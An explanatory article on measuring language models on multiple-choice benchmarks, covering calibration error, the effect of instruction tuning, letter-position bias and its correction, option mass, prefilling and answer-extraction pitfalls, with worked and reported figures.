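Two models can give their answers similar probabilities but differ widely in accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) grouped answers to American medical licensing questions by the probability of the chosen option. When GPT-4 gave its choice a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. To interpret a probability of 0.96, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model is right at that level and why it favoured that option.

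### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. To check this, an evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by the probability of the chosen option. The evaluator then compares each bin's average probability, called its confidence, with the share of its answers that are correct. This is an invented reliability table for 1,000 questions:

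| Probability of the chosen option | Questions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.50 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the questions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

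*B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. In the example, the sum is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.17, or 12.2%. The model is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals the difference between its mean confidence (74.8%) and its accuracy (62.6%).

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers with a confidence of 0.62, of which 52% are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.68, of which 78% are correct. Each group is off by 0.10, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so its gap is zero. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each of ten bins, while other researchers use bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

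### Why neither calibration nor confidence is enough

Perfect calibration does not require any knowledge of the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 on every question will be right about 25% of the time, so its ECE will be close to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

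*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 2.3% on DROP, a reading comprehension test. The model's stated confidence clustered around its overall accuracy. But a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure, called the AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not.

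High confidence doesn't require knowledge either. Multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1, which is the same as lowering the temperature, raises the top option's probability without changing the order of the options. If we multiply Model 2's logits in the Python example by 20, its probability for B rises from 0.30 to 0.98, slightly above Model 1's 0.97. Its answer to each question would stay the same, and it would have learned nothing about Python.

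An evaluator can also use temperature to improve an overconfident model's calibration, by choosing the value above 1 that works best on questions with known answers. This brings the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy on average, but it can't correct a wrong answer.

### What post-training does to calibration

Early evidence suggested that base models were well calibrated and that later training made them overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. With lettered options, the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, they saw no clear relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

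They also tested versions of these models trained further on human preferences. These looked very badly calibrated at a temperature of 1, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. At that temperature, Model 1's 0.97 would become 0.68. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

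One explanation is that pretraining minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, whereas training on preferences doesn't use one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three models descended from Mistral 7B. The base model and a version tuned on example responses, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated than a version that also learned from pairs of better and worse responses. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from only one family of models, and the paper measured calibration over the meanings of written answers instead of over option letters.

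For option letters, the best recent figures come from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open-weight models on MMLU with letter scoring, before and after instruction tuning. These are the results in per cent:

| | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 16.7 |
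| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 5.7 | 79.3 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 4.3 | 73.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 4.0 | 83.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 6.2 | 58.1 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 10.3 | 74.5 | 24.5 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. Its ECE is about the same as its error rate, as we would expect if it put nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it was right. (The paper describes its calculation as covering all four options, but the Brier score it gives for this model, 0.42, would then be impossible at 58% accuracy. The figures make sense if they cover only the chosen option.)

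The tuned models in the table answered through a chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. The researchers also ran them without it to separate the template's effect from that of the training. The training accounted for 13.1 points of the average rise in ECE and the template for another 2.7. The template also affects how a model judges an answer. Under P(True), the six models gave an answer 16 points more confidence on average when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message.

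Instruction tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on identifying what a user's message asks for. In eight pairs of base and tuned models, tuning made calibration worse in five and better in three. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 17.3% to 6.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 39.6% to 32.9%, although tuning had worsened its calibration on MMLU. The confidence measure was approximate because it came from free text, but the result suggests that calibration on one task may not carry over to another.

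*RL-ARC* (2026) argues that the training of reasoning models tends to reinforce overconfident reasoning, because the reward for a correct answer ignores confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECEs above 30% on mathematics problems even before this training, and the models' confidence rose further during it. That study did not measure confidence with multiple-choice option probabilities, so the size of the error may differ on tests like MMLU.

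When a model reasons before answering, agreement between repeated samples may be a better measure of its confidence than the probability of the answer's tokens. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made token probability less well calibrated, in one case raising its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.7% to 20.0%. But agreement between samples became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. Token probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, while agreement between samples had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. A likely reason is that separate samples can reach different answers through reasoning, and the final token's probability in one sample can't reflect that variation.

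There is little evidence about how well calibrated the leading commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An evaluator should treat a tuned model's probability of 0.97 as unchecked until a reliability table on similar questions supports it.

### Preference for a letter

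Calibration describes how often a model is right at a given probability, but it leaves open why the model favoured the option. One possible reason is the option's letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and measured what happened to accuracy on MMLU when they moved every correct answer to the same letter. These are three of the models, with accuracy in per cent:

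| | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

In the original order, GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama by 14 points. With every answer at A, Llama was ahead.

A model might prefer the letter A itself or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, the researchers measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. It was 5.5 points with the usual prompt, 5.1 when they shuffled the letters (so that B might label the third option), and 1.0 when they removed the letters. The letters were therefore the main cause of this model's bias. Some other models, such as Falcon 40B, still had a marked bias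 without letters, so position mattered too. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options without bias didn't help, and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly.

### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which they call PriDe. It treats the probability of each letter as the product of two preferences:

$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_d\,b_{o(d)}$$

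Here π<sub>d</sub> is the model's prior preference for letter *d*, and *b<sub>o(d)</sub>* is its preference for the content of the option beside that letter. *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The correction assumes that neither preference changes when the options are reordered.

To estimate the prior, the evaluator asks a question with *n* options *n* times, rotating the options so that each one appears once at each letter. Averaging the log-probability of a letter over these orders gives:

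$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P(d \mid x^{I}) = \log \pi_d + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\log b_o + C$$

Here *x<sup>I</sup>* is the prompt with the options in order *I*. Every option has appeared once beside every letter, so the middle term is the same for all letters. The constant *C*, which comes from the values of *Z*, is also the same. Softmax ignores anything that all the letters share, so applying it to these averages leaves only the prior:

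$$\pi_d = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P(d \mid x^{I})\Big)$$

Dividing each letter's observed probability by its prior, then rescaling, gives the model's preference for the content.

A question with two options is enough to show this. Suppose a model answers A both times, first when A is wrong and then when A is right:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First order, key at B | 0.61 | 0.39 |
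| Second order, key at A | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Estimated prior, after rescaling | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First order divided by the prior | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Corrected probabilities for the first order | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model leans towards the correct content, at 0.60, but in the first order its stronger preference for A hid this.

The correction needs no answer key and little extra computation. The evaluator can estimate the model's prior preference for each option letter from about 5% of the questions and apply the average to the rest. For a test of 1,000 four-option questions, this takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 runs, compared with 4,000 for rotating the options in every question. This works because a model's letter preferences are fairly similar across subjects, though accuracy can fall slightly when the prior comes from very different material.

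Zheng and colleagues describe the corrected number as the model's true belief about the content, but this is accurate only if the two assumptions hold. The correction mostly changes low-confidence answers, as the arithmetic would suggest. Correcting for a prior of 0.70 to 0.30 can reverse a lead of 0.61 to 0.39 but not one of 0.97 to 0.03. It therefore doesn't fix a confident misconception, nor does it remove a preference for the longest option.

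### Letter preference in recent models

Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, give more recent figures. CARTE has 3,132 questions about the regions of France, each with five options, and the researchers used letter scoring on 32 open-weight models. They measured letter preference with this index:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell=A}^{E}|p_\ell - q_\ell|$$

Here *p<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the share of questions on which the model chose letter *ℓ*, and *q<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the share on which that letter was correct. If each letter is correct 20% of the time, a model that always answers D has an index of 80 points. The table shows four of the models with no worked examples and with three:

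| | Bias, no examples | Bias, three examples | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luciole 23B Instruct | 2.7 | 3.4 | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.7 | 5.6 | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Claire-Mistral 7B (base) | 34.5 | 4.6 | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Claire 7B (base) | 50.9 | 34.5 | 22.1% | 20.8% |

Without examples, the 14 instruction-tuned models that scored above 60% had an index between 2.7 and 10.7. These figures look small partly because accurate models have less room for bias. Only wrong answers can unbalance the letters, so the index can't exceed the error rate. Qwen3.5 9B got 28% of the questions wrong, so its index of 10.7 is more than a third of its maximum possible value.

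Worked examples helped some base models a lot. A single example reduced Claire-Mistral's index from 34.5 to 4.8 and raised its accuracy by ten points, so many of its earlier errors probably came from the format rather than ignorance of France. For Claire 7B, examples reduced the bias but left accuracy near the 20% expected from chance. Among the 14 tuned models, three examples lowered the index for eight and raised it for six. The order of the answers in the examples also matters. When the same letter was correct in every example, the models tested on NonsenseQA copied it.

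A model can have letter preferences even when its index is near zero. It could favour A on history questions and E on geography questions, and the two preferences would cancel in the total.

### Checks for a confident guess

An evaluator can look for other explanations of a high probability by changing the prompt. Suppose three models each give the key, at B, a probability of 0.97. One knows the fact, another prefers the letter B, and another recognises the key from clues in the options. Their key probabilities might change like this (the numbers are invented):

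| Change to the prompt | Knows the fact | Prefers B | Uses clues in the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Key moved from B to D | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Question removed | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Question reworded | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Permuting the options exposes a model's preference for B, but not its use of clues, because the clues move with the options. Removing the question exposes both, but a high probability without the question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The model may have worked out the missing question from the options, as LLaMA-2 sometimes did.

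A large drop in an option's probability when the question is removed shows that the probability depended on something in the question, but this could be a loose association rather than knowledge. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. A model that links "ark" and "animals" to "two" would give "two" a lower probability without the question, but it might give the same high probability whether the question named Noah or Moses. The evaluator could test for this by changing the name and checking whether the probability changes.

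### Asking in other words

Rewording a question tests whether a model's success depends on one phrasing. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) applied this test to wrong answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without answer options. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI and checked that the new wording added no hints. They also varied the instructions and the temperature. If any version produced the correct answer, they counted the knowledge as accessible.

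With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers became correct in at least one version. Another 36% stayed wrong and confident in every version, and for the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at least once but was never right. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the confident group shrank to 4% and the uncertain group grew to 32%.

So a wrong answer often doesn't mean that the information is missing, but one correct answer among many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. For questions that at least one paraphrase corrected, the median share of correct answers over the 30 paraphrases was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Lucky guesses could explain part of these corrections. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer and each paraphrase is an independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. On a four-option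 test, where a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time, that chance is 94%, so a single success would be nearly worthless as evidence of knowledge. It is better to look at the average key probability over all the paraphrases and how much the probability varies among them.

The 36% also doesn't measure how much knowledge the models lack, because further paraphrases might produce some of the correct answers. More paraphrases can lower the share of answers that no version corrects but can't raise it, so Kim and colleagues treat that share as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. Consistent success is also ambiguous, because a model that can pick out the correct answer from the options will get every rewording of the question right.

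### Comparing answers with the training data

An evaluator can also check whether the model has had a chance to learn the fact. This requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. *LUMOS* uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. Another model wrote the "seen" multiple-choice questions from documents in that text. The "unseen" questions concern events after March 25, 2025, the cutoff date the researchers used for OLMo 2.

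The table gives results for academic documents and for RealTime QA, a set of questions about the news. The answer probability is the average probability the model assigns to each token of the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

| | Seen, accuracy | Seen, answer probability | Unseen, accuracy | Unseen, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.5 | 63.2 | 33.9 | 28.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 79.8 | 29.7 | 38.2 | 15.7 |
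| OLMo 2 32B | 83.0 | 57.1 | 43.6 | 30.2 |

Each model gave the correct answer about twice as much probability on seen material as on unseen material. But the probabilities are a poor guide to which model knows more. The 13B model was more accurate than the 7B model on the seen questions, yet it gave the correct answers less than half the probability that the 7B model did.

Accuracy also depended on how often a subject appeared in the training text. The 32B model correctly answered 92% of questions about frequently mentioned people, places and other entities, and 68% of questions about entities that appeared exactly once. The 7B model correctly answered 87% and 54%.

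The 32B model answered 43.6% of the questions about unseen events correctly, well above the 25% expected from chance. Correcting for guessing would give an estimate that the model knew 25% of the answers, even though the events took place after its training cutoff. The model may have ruled out implausible options or reasoned from older facts.

Written reasoning raised the probabilities without improving accuracy. On the unseen news questions, it raised the 7B model's probability for the correct answer from 28% to 53%, while the model's accuracy fell from 34% to 32%.

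The researchers also asked each model whether its own answers were correct. The 32B model's judgments were right for 84% of its answers on the seen academic questions and 55% on the unseen news questions, which *LUMOS* interprets as a collapse in self-assessment. The evidence for that is weak, because the model would have scored about 83% and 44% by calling every answer correct, those being its accuracies on the two sets. The 32B model therefore showed little ability to spot its own errors even on familiar material. The 7B model's judgments were right for 28% of its answers on the seen questions, close to the 24% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong.

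The design probably exaggerates the gap between seen and unseen material. To keep out facts the models might have learned before the cutoff, the researchers removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly in 11 attempts without options. This filter also removed the easier questions. A gap remained without it, though its size varied. The seen and unseen questions also came from different sources, so they may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

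Searching the training text also has limits. The researchers counted exact matches of names, which can miss a fact expressed in other words and can count a document that mentions a person without stating the fact. Even a perfect search would show only that the model could have learned the fact. The 7B model missed about 30% of the questions drawn from web pages in its training text. When it answered correctly, the search couldn't show whether it had learned the fact or only a familiar string of words.

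## Do the option probabilities match the answer the model writes?

Moving the key or rewording the question is a useful check only if the evaluator reads the probabilities at the point where the model answers. Letter scoring reads them at the first token of the reply, and chatbots often start a reply with something other than a letter. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its next token after the Python question, where B is the key (the numbers are invented):

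| Sure | The | A | B | D | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Letter scoring records A, a wrong answer. Under greedy choice, the model starts its reply with "Sure" and may well go on to answer B. The probabilities of the three letters cover only the 5.5% of samples that would start with one of them. The 0.03 for A is also ambiguous, because it includes replies that start with the English article, such as "A plus sign joins two strings".

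A model may also write out its reasoning before it gives a letter, or it may refuse to answer. When it refuses, letter scoring records an answer the model never gives.

When a reply opens in prose, the probability of its first token mostly reflects how the model usually begins its replies. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without answer options. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to start with a token ranked second to twentieth instead, it solved nearly as many problems. A probability of 0.995 at that position is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the answer will be right.

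### The first measurements

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer on MMLU. They asked six instruction-tuned models to give only a single letter and used a trained classifier to read the choice from each reply. These are five of the models, with all figures in per cent:

| | Different choice | Accuracy by letter probability | Accuracy by written answer |
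|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The accuracy scores don't show most of the disagreement between the two methods. For Llama 2 7B, the methods recorded different choices on half the questions, but their scores differ by only six points. The gap is small because some of the disagreements raised one method's score, some raised the other's, and on many questions both choices were wrong.

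Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there, while letter scoring still gave it some marks. Which score to use depends on the purpose of the test. A user would get no answer, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

Giving the model an example of the format didn't solve the problem. On survey questions about public issues, the researchers added a template that ended with "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only told it to start its answer with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

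Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, let models reply freely and found a much larger mismatch for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model. Its most probable letter matched its written answer on only 39% of MMLU questions, compared with 85% to 90% for Mistral models told to give a single letter. The difference in prompts probably accounts for much of this gap. Similar scores also don't mean that the two methods choose the same options. In the same paper, Llama 2 70B scored 56.6% by letter probability and 55.5% by written answer, but the methods chose different options on 15.5% of the questions.

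*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's written answers are noisier than its most probable option letters by shuffling the options and measuring how much each kind of answer varied. For Gemma 7B, the two differed on 56.8% of MMLU questions. The written answers were more accurate (50.8% against 30.2%) and more stable, with an entropy over the shuffled orders of 0.56 bits against 0.87. For Mistral 7B, the two kinds of answer mostly agreed and were equally stable.

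Gemma 7B usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the probabilities at the third token, where the letter would normally come, which helped only slightly. They also tried PriDe, the correction that divides out a model's preference for certain letters, but for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B the written answers were still less biased than the corrected probabilities. This makes sense, because PriDe only redistributes probability among the letters and can't recover an answer that the model has not yet begun to give.

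### Human readers as the standard

These comparisons used a classifier to decide what a reply meant. Molfese and colleagues instead had four people read 1,000 replies and record the chosen letter or the lack of a valid answer. The replies came from eight models, each with one to eight billion parameters, answering questions from a corrected version of MMLU.

The table shows how closely each automatic method agreed with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa and scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers. The last row compares the readers with each other.

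| | No format given | Reasoning requested | Format specified | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Asking for a fixed format, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, raised the agreement of letter scoring from 74.7 to 94.1. But it also lowered accuracy, measured with xFinder, by 1.7 points overall and by 2.5 points in science and mathematics, where writing out some working helps most.

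### How large the gap is now

The gap has not disappeared with newer models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One of them, RedSage-Bench, has 30,000 questions. These are the scores of two models on it, in per cent:

| | Highest-probability option | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6 | 45.7 |
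| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2 | 85.9 |

Gemma 4 led by 27 points under the first method and trailed by 40 under the second. Most models were much less affected. Among the eight whose scores changed, the median gap was 2.8 points.

The causes probably differ between the two models, though the audit doesn't isolate them. Gemma 4's generated score came from a pattern-matching rule that may have missed many correct answers. On another benchmark in the audit, the model copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of answering. When the researchers standardised the prompts and used a language model to extract the answers, Gemma 4 rose five places on RedSage-Bench. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning, and scoring its options directly may have kept it from benefiting from that reasoning.

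Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the model fixed and changed only how he tested it. He gave Qwen3-14B the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | What he scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | generated answer | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | generated answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | letter probabilities | 75.8% |
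| Chat template | letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The third row shows that letter scoring can give almost the same accuracy as generated answers. It failed in the fourth row because, with the chat template, the model did not reliably begin its answer with the letter. The score of 21.1% is below the 25% expected from chance, so we can learn very little from it about what the model knows.

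Adding a fixed amount to letter scores can't fix this because the gap between letter scoring and generated answers varies by model. With a chat template, it was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. Verma suggests possible reasons, such as where each template places the answer, but does not test them. He recommends reading a small sample of replies before a full run, which would have revealed the failure in the fourth row.

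### Option mass

An evaluator can also catch this kind of failure from the probabilities, by checking how much of the total the permitted options hold. This is the option mass, which Guo and colleagues define as:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_{t \in F} P(t \mid x)$$

Here *x* is everything up to the point where the evaluator reads the probabilities, and *F* is the set of first tokens of the permitted options. Each token counts once, even if several options start with it. In the invented example with "Sure", the option mass is at most 0.07, which is a clear warning.

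Rescaling removes that warning because dividing the probabilities of all the permitted letters by a billion would leave the option probabilities unchanged.

Guo and colleagues found a case this extreme. Their prompt contained a short note about a passage, followed by a reading-comprehension question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 people who had seen only the note would answer correctly, and told the model to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. These were some of Qwen3-4B's probabilities for its first token:

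| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 (rounded) |
| 5 | 0.00000000000527 |
| First tokens of all five permitted numbers | 0.00000000000536 |

The permitted answers had a total probability of about five in a trillion. The model was about to answer the reading question first, and when the researchers let it continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. Rescaling over the first tokens of the permitted answers still gives 50 a probability of 0.98, which looks like a confident forecast.

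An answer letter was the most probable token on 118 of 120 such prompts. The quoted instruction caused this, at least for the three Qwen3 models in a related test. When the researchers deleted the instruction, none of the three made an answer letter the most probable token on any of 64 questions.

An evaluator can check option mass on any test because it doesn't require an answer key. Guo and colleagues treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a sign of a problem. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, use option mass to choose prompts. They wrote four versions and, for each model, kept the one that led the model to put the most probability on the answer letters.

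The evaluator has to measure the model's probabilities before any software restricts the output. Some programs use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that doesn't fit a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the model always appears to give a permitted answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids this by running the finished answer through the model again and reading the probabilities without the restriction.

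### Writing the start of the reply

One way to raise a low option mass is to prefill the reply, which means writing its first words for the model so that an option comes naturally next. Guo and colleagues, who credit the method to a 2025 paper by Cappelletti and colleagues, started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " and read the probabilities of the numbers that could follow. This raised the median option mass from below one half to above it in all nine models they tested.

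The researchers then tested the forecasts on 240 passages. Each model answered the reading question from the note alone, and the researchers compared its forecasts with whether its answer was right. They measured how well the forecasts separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.493, no better than chance, to 0.615.

The forecasts' average squared error fell from 0.475 to 0.254, which is slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time. The new forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking questions but still useless as probabilities.

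Reading the number the model wrote gave an AUROC 0.077 lower, on average over four models, than reading the probabilities after the pre-written opening. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly distinguish between passages. In this experiment, the probabilities contained information that the written numbers did not, but the evaluator had to read them in the right place.

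A high option mass does not by itself make a score useful. When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction instead of starting the reply with a pre-written opening, the median option mass on the Qwen3 models rose above 0.9998. But across the four models, the forecasts were worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC 0.049 lower than with the pre-written opening.

A score can still be useful when the option mass is low, as their P(True) results on trivia questions showed. This was also true on MMLU, where the words "True" and "False" together held less than a billionth of the probability on typical questions. The probability of "True" alone ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503. Dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.660. Pre-writing the opening and comparing the labels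 (A) and (B) gave 0.632, which was not clearly different from 0.660.

The ratio between two option probabilities can be informative even when both are tiny. A model that is a thousand times less likely than usual to write either "True" or "False" may still give "True" the higher probability for correct answers. But in the forecasting task, rescaling the tiny probabilities gave a score no better than chance. A low option mass is therefore a reason to test the score on questions with known answers, but it doesn't predict the result.

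Writing the start of the reply for the model also changes what the evaluator measures. If the reply already begins "The answer is (", a model that would have refused has to pick a letter, which can reveal knowledge that a refusal would hide. A model that would have reasoned for a page has to answer without that reasoning, which can make it look less capable than it is.

### Errors in reading the text

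Scoring the generated answer avoids these problems, but it requires extracting the answer from the text, and the choice of method can change the score. In an extreme case from Taiwan's national examinations, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* that the same model scored 20.8% on one civics subject with one extraction method and 93.9% with another.

The first method sent the question alone and searched the reply for a letter. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and once the program extracted "W", which was not an option. The second method told the model to put its final letter inside a box command, typesetting code that a program can easily find. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the test setup. That is fair, but extraction was not the only cause, because the box instruction also changed what the model wrote.

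A single character in the prompt greatly lowered another model's score. The researchers had used 甲 to illustrate the answer format. It is the first in a traditional series of Chinese characters used as labels, much like A, B, C and D. Mistral Large, which has 675 billion parameters, answered with characters from this series throughout, and the program couldn't read those answers. The model scored 58.2%, the lowest of those tested. After the researchers removed the example, it scored 83.9%, the highest. One Qwen model lost only 17 of its 60,389 answers to the same problem, so the example changed the ranking as well as the scores.

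A more lenient rule can also be unfair. Until October 2026, the public leaderboard searched the whole reply for a letter whenever a model hadn't used the box, so it graded models that ignored the instruction more leniently than models that followed it. One model that used the box on 6% of exam questions ranked above another that used it on 95%. When the researchers applied the strict rule to every model, 49 of the 215 published scores changed by more than ten points.

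They now publish the share of replies with a readable answer beside each score. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, has a strict score of 16.5% on the examinations, but the model boxed its answer on only 32.2% of the questions, so about half of its boxed answers were right. Searching the full text of its replies gives a similar figure, 47.9%, so formatting accounts for most of its low strict score.

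The program that generates the reply can cause failures before extraction begins. RedSage-Bench stops a reply at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 scored zero because its reasoning contained a line break before the answer. When allowed to finish, it scored the 85.9% shown in the table above. On another benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the test set a limit of five tokens for GPT-5.4's replies, but the service didn't accept limits below 16 and returned an error every time. The scoring program searched the error messages for letters and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

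Verma measured the effect of answer extraction alone by scoring the same saved replies with three extraction rules. The replies were Qwen3-8B's answers to the mathematics problems in GSM8K, which require a number rather than a letter. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in each reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a special marker, and 54.6% when it looked for phrases such as "final answer" or an equals sign. The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

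An evaluator also has to decide what to do with replies from which no rule can extract an answer. On a cybersecurity task about identifying the type of flaw behind a vulnerability, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. Its accuracy was 100% if unreadable replies were excluded and 0.2% if they counted as wrong. Counting unreadable replies as answers can also distort other statistics. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until the researchers excluded replies that matched no option.

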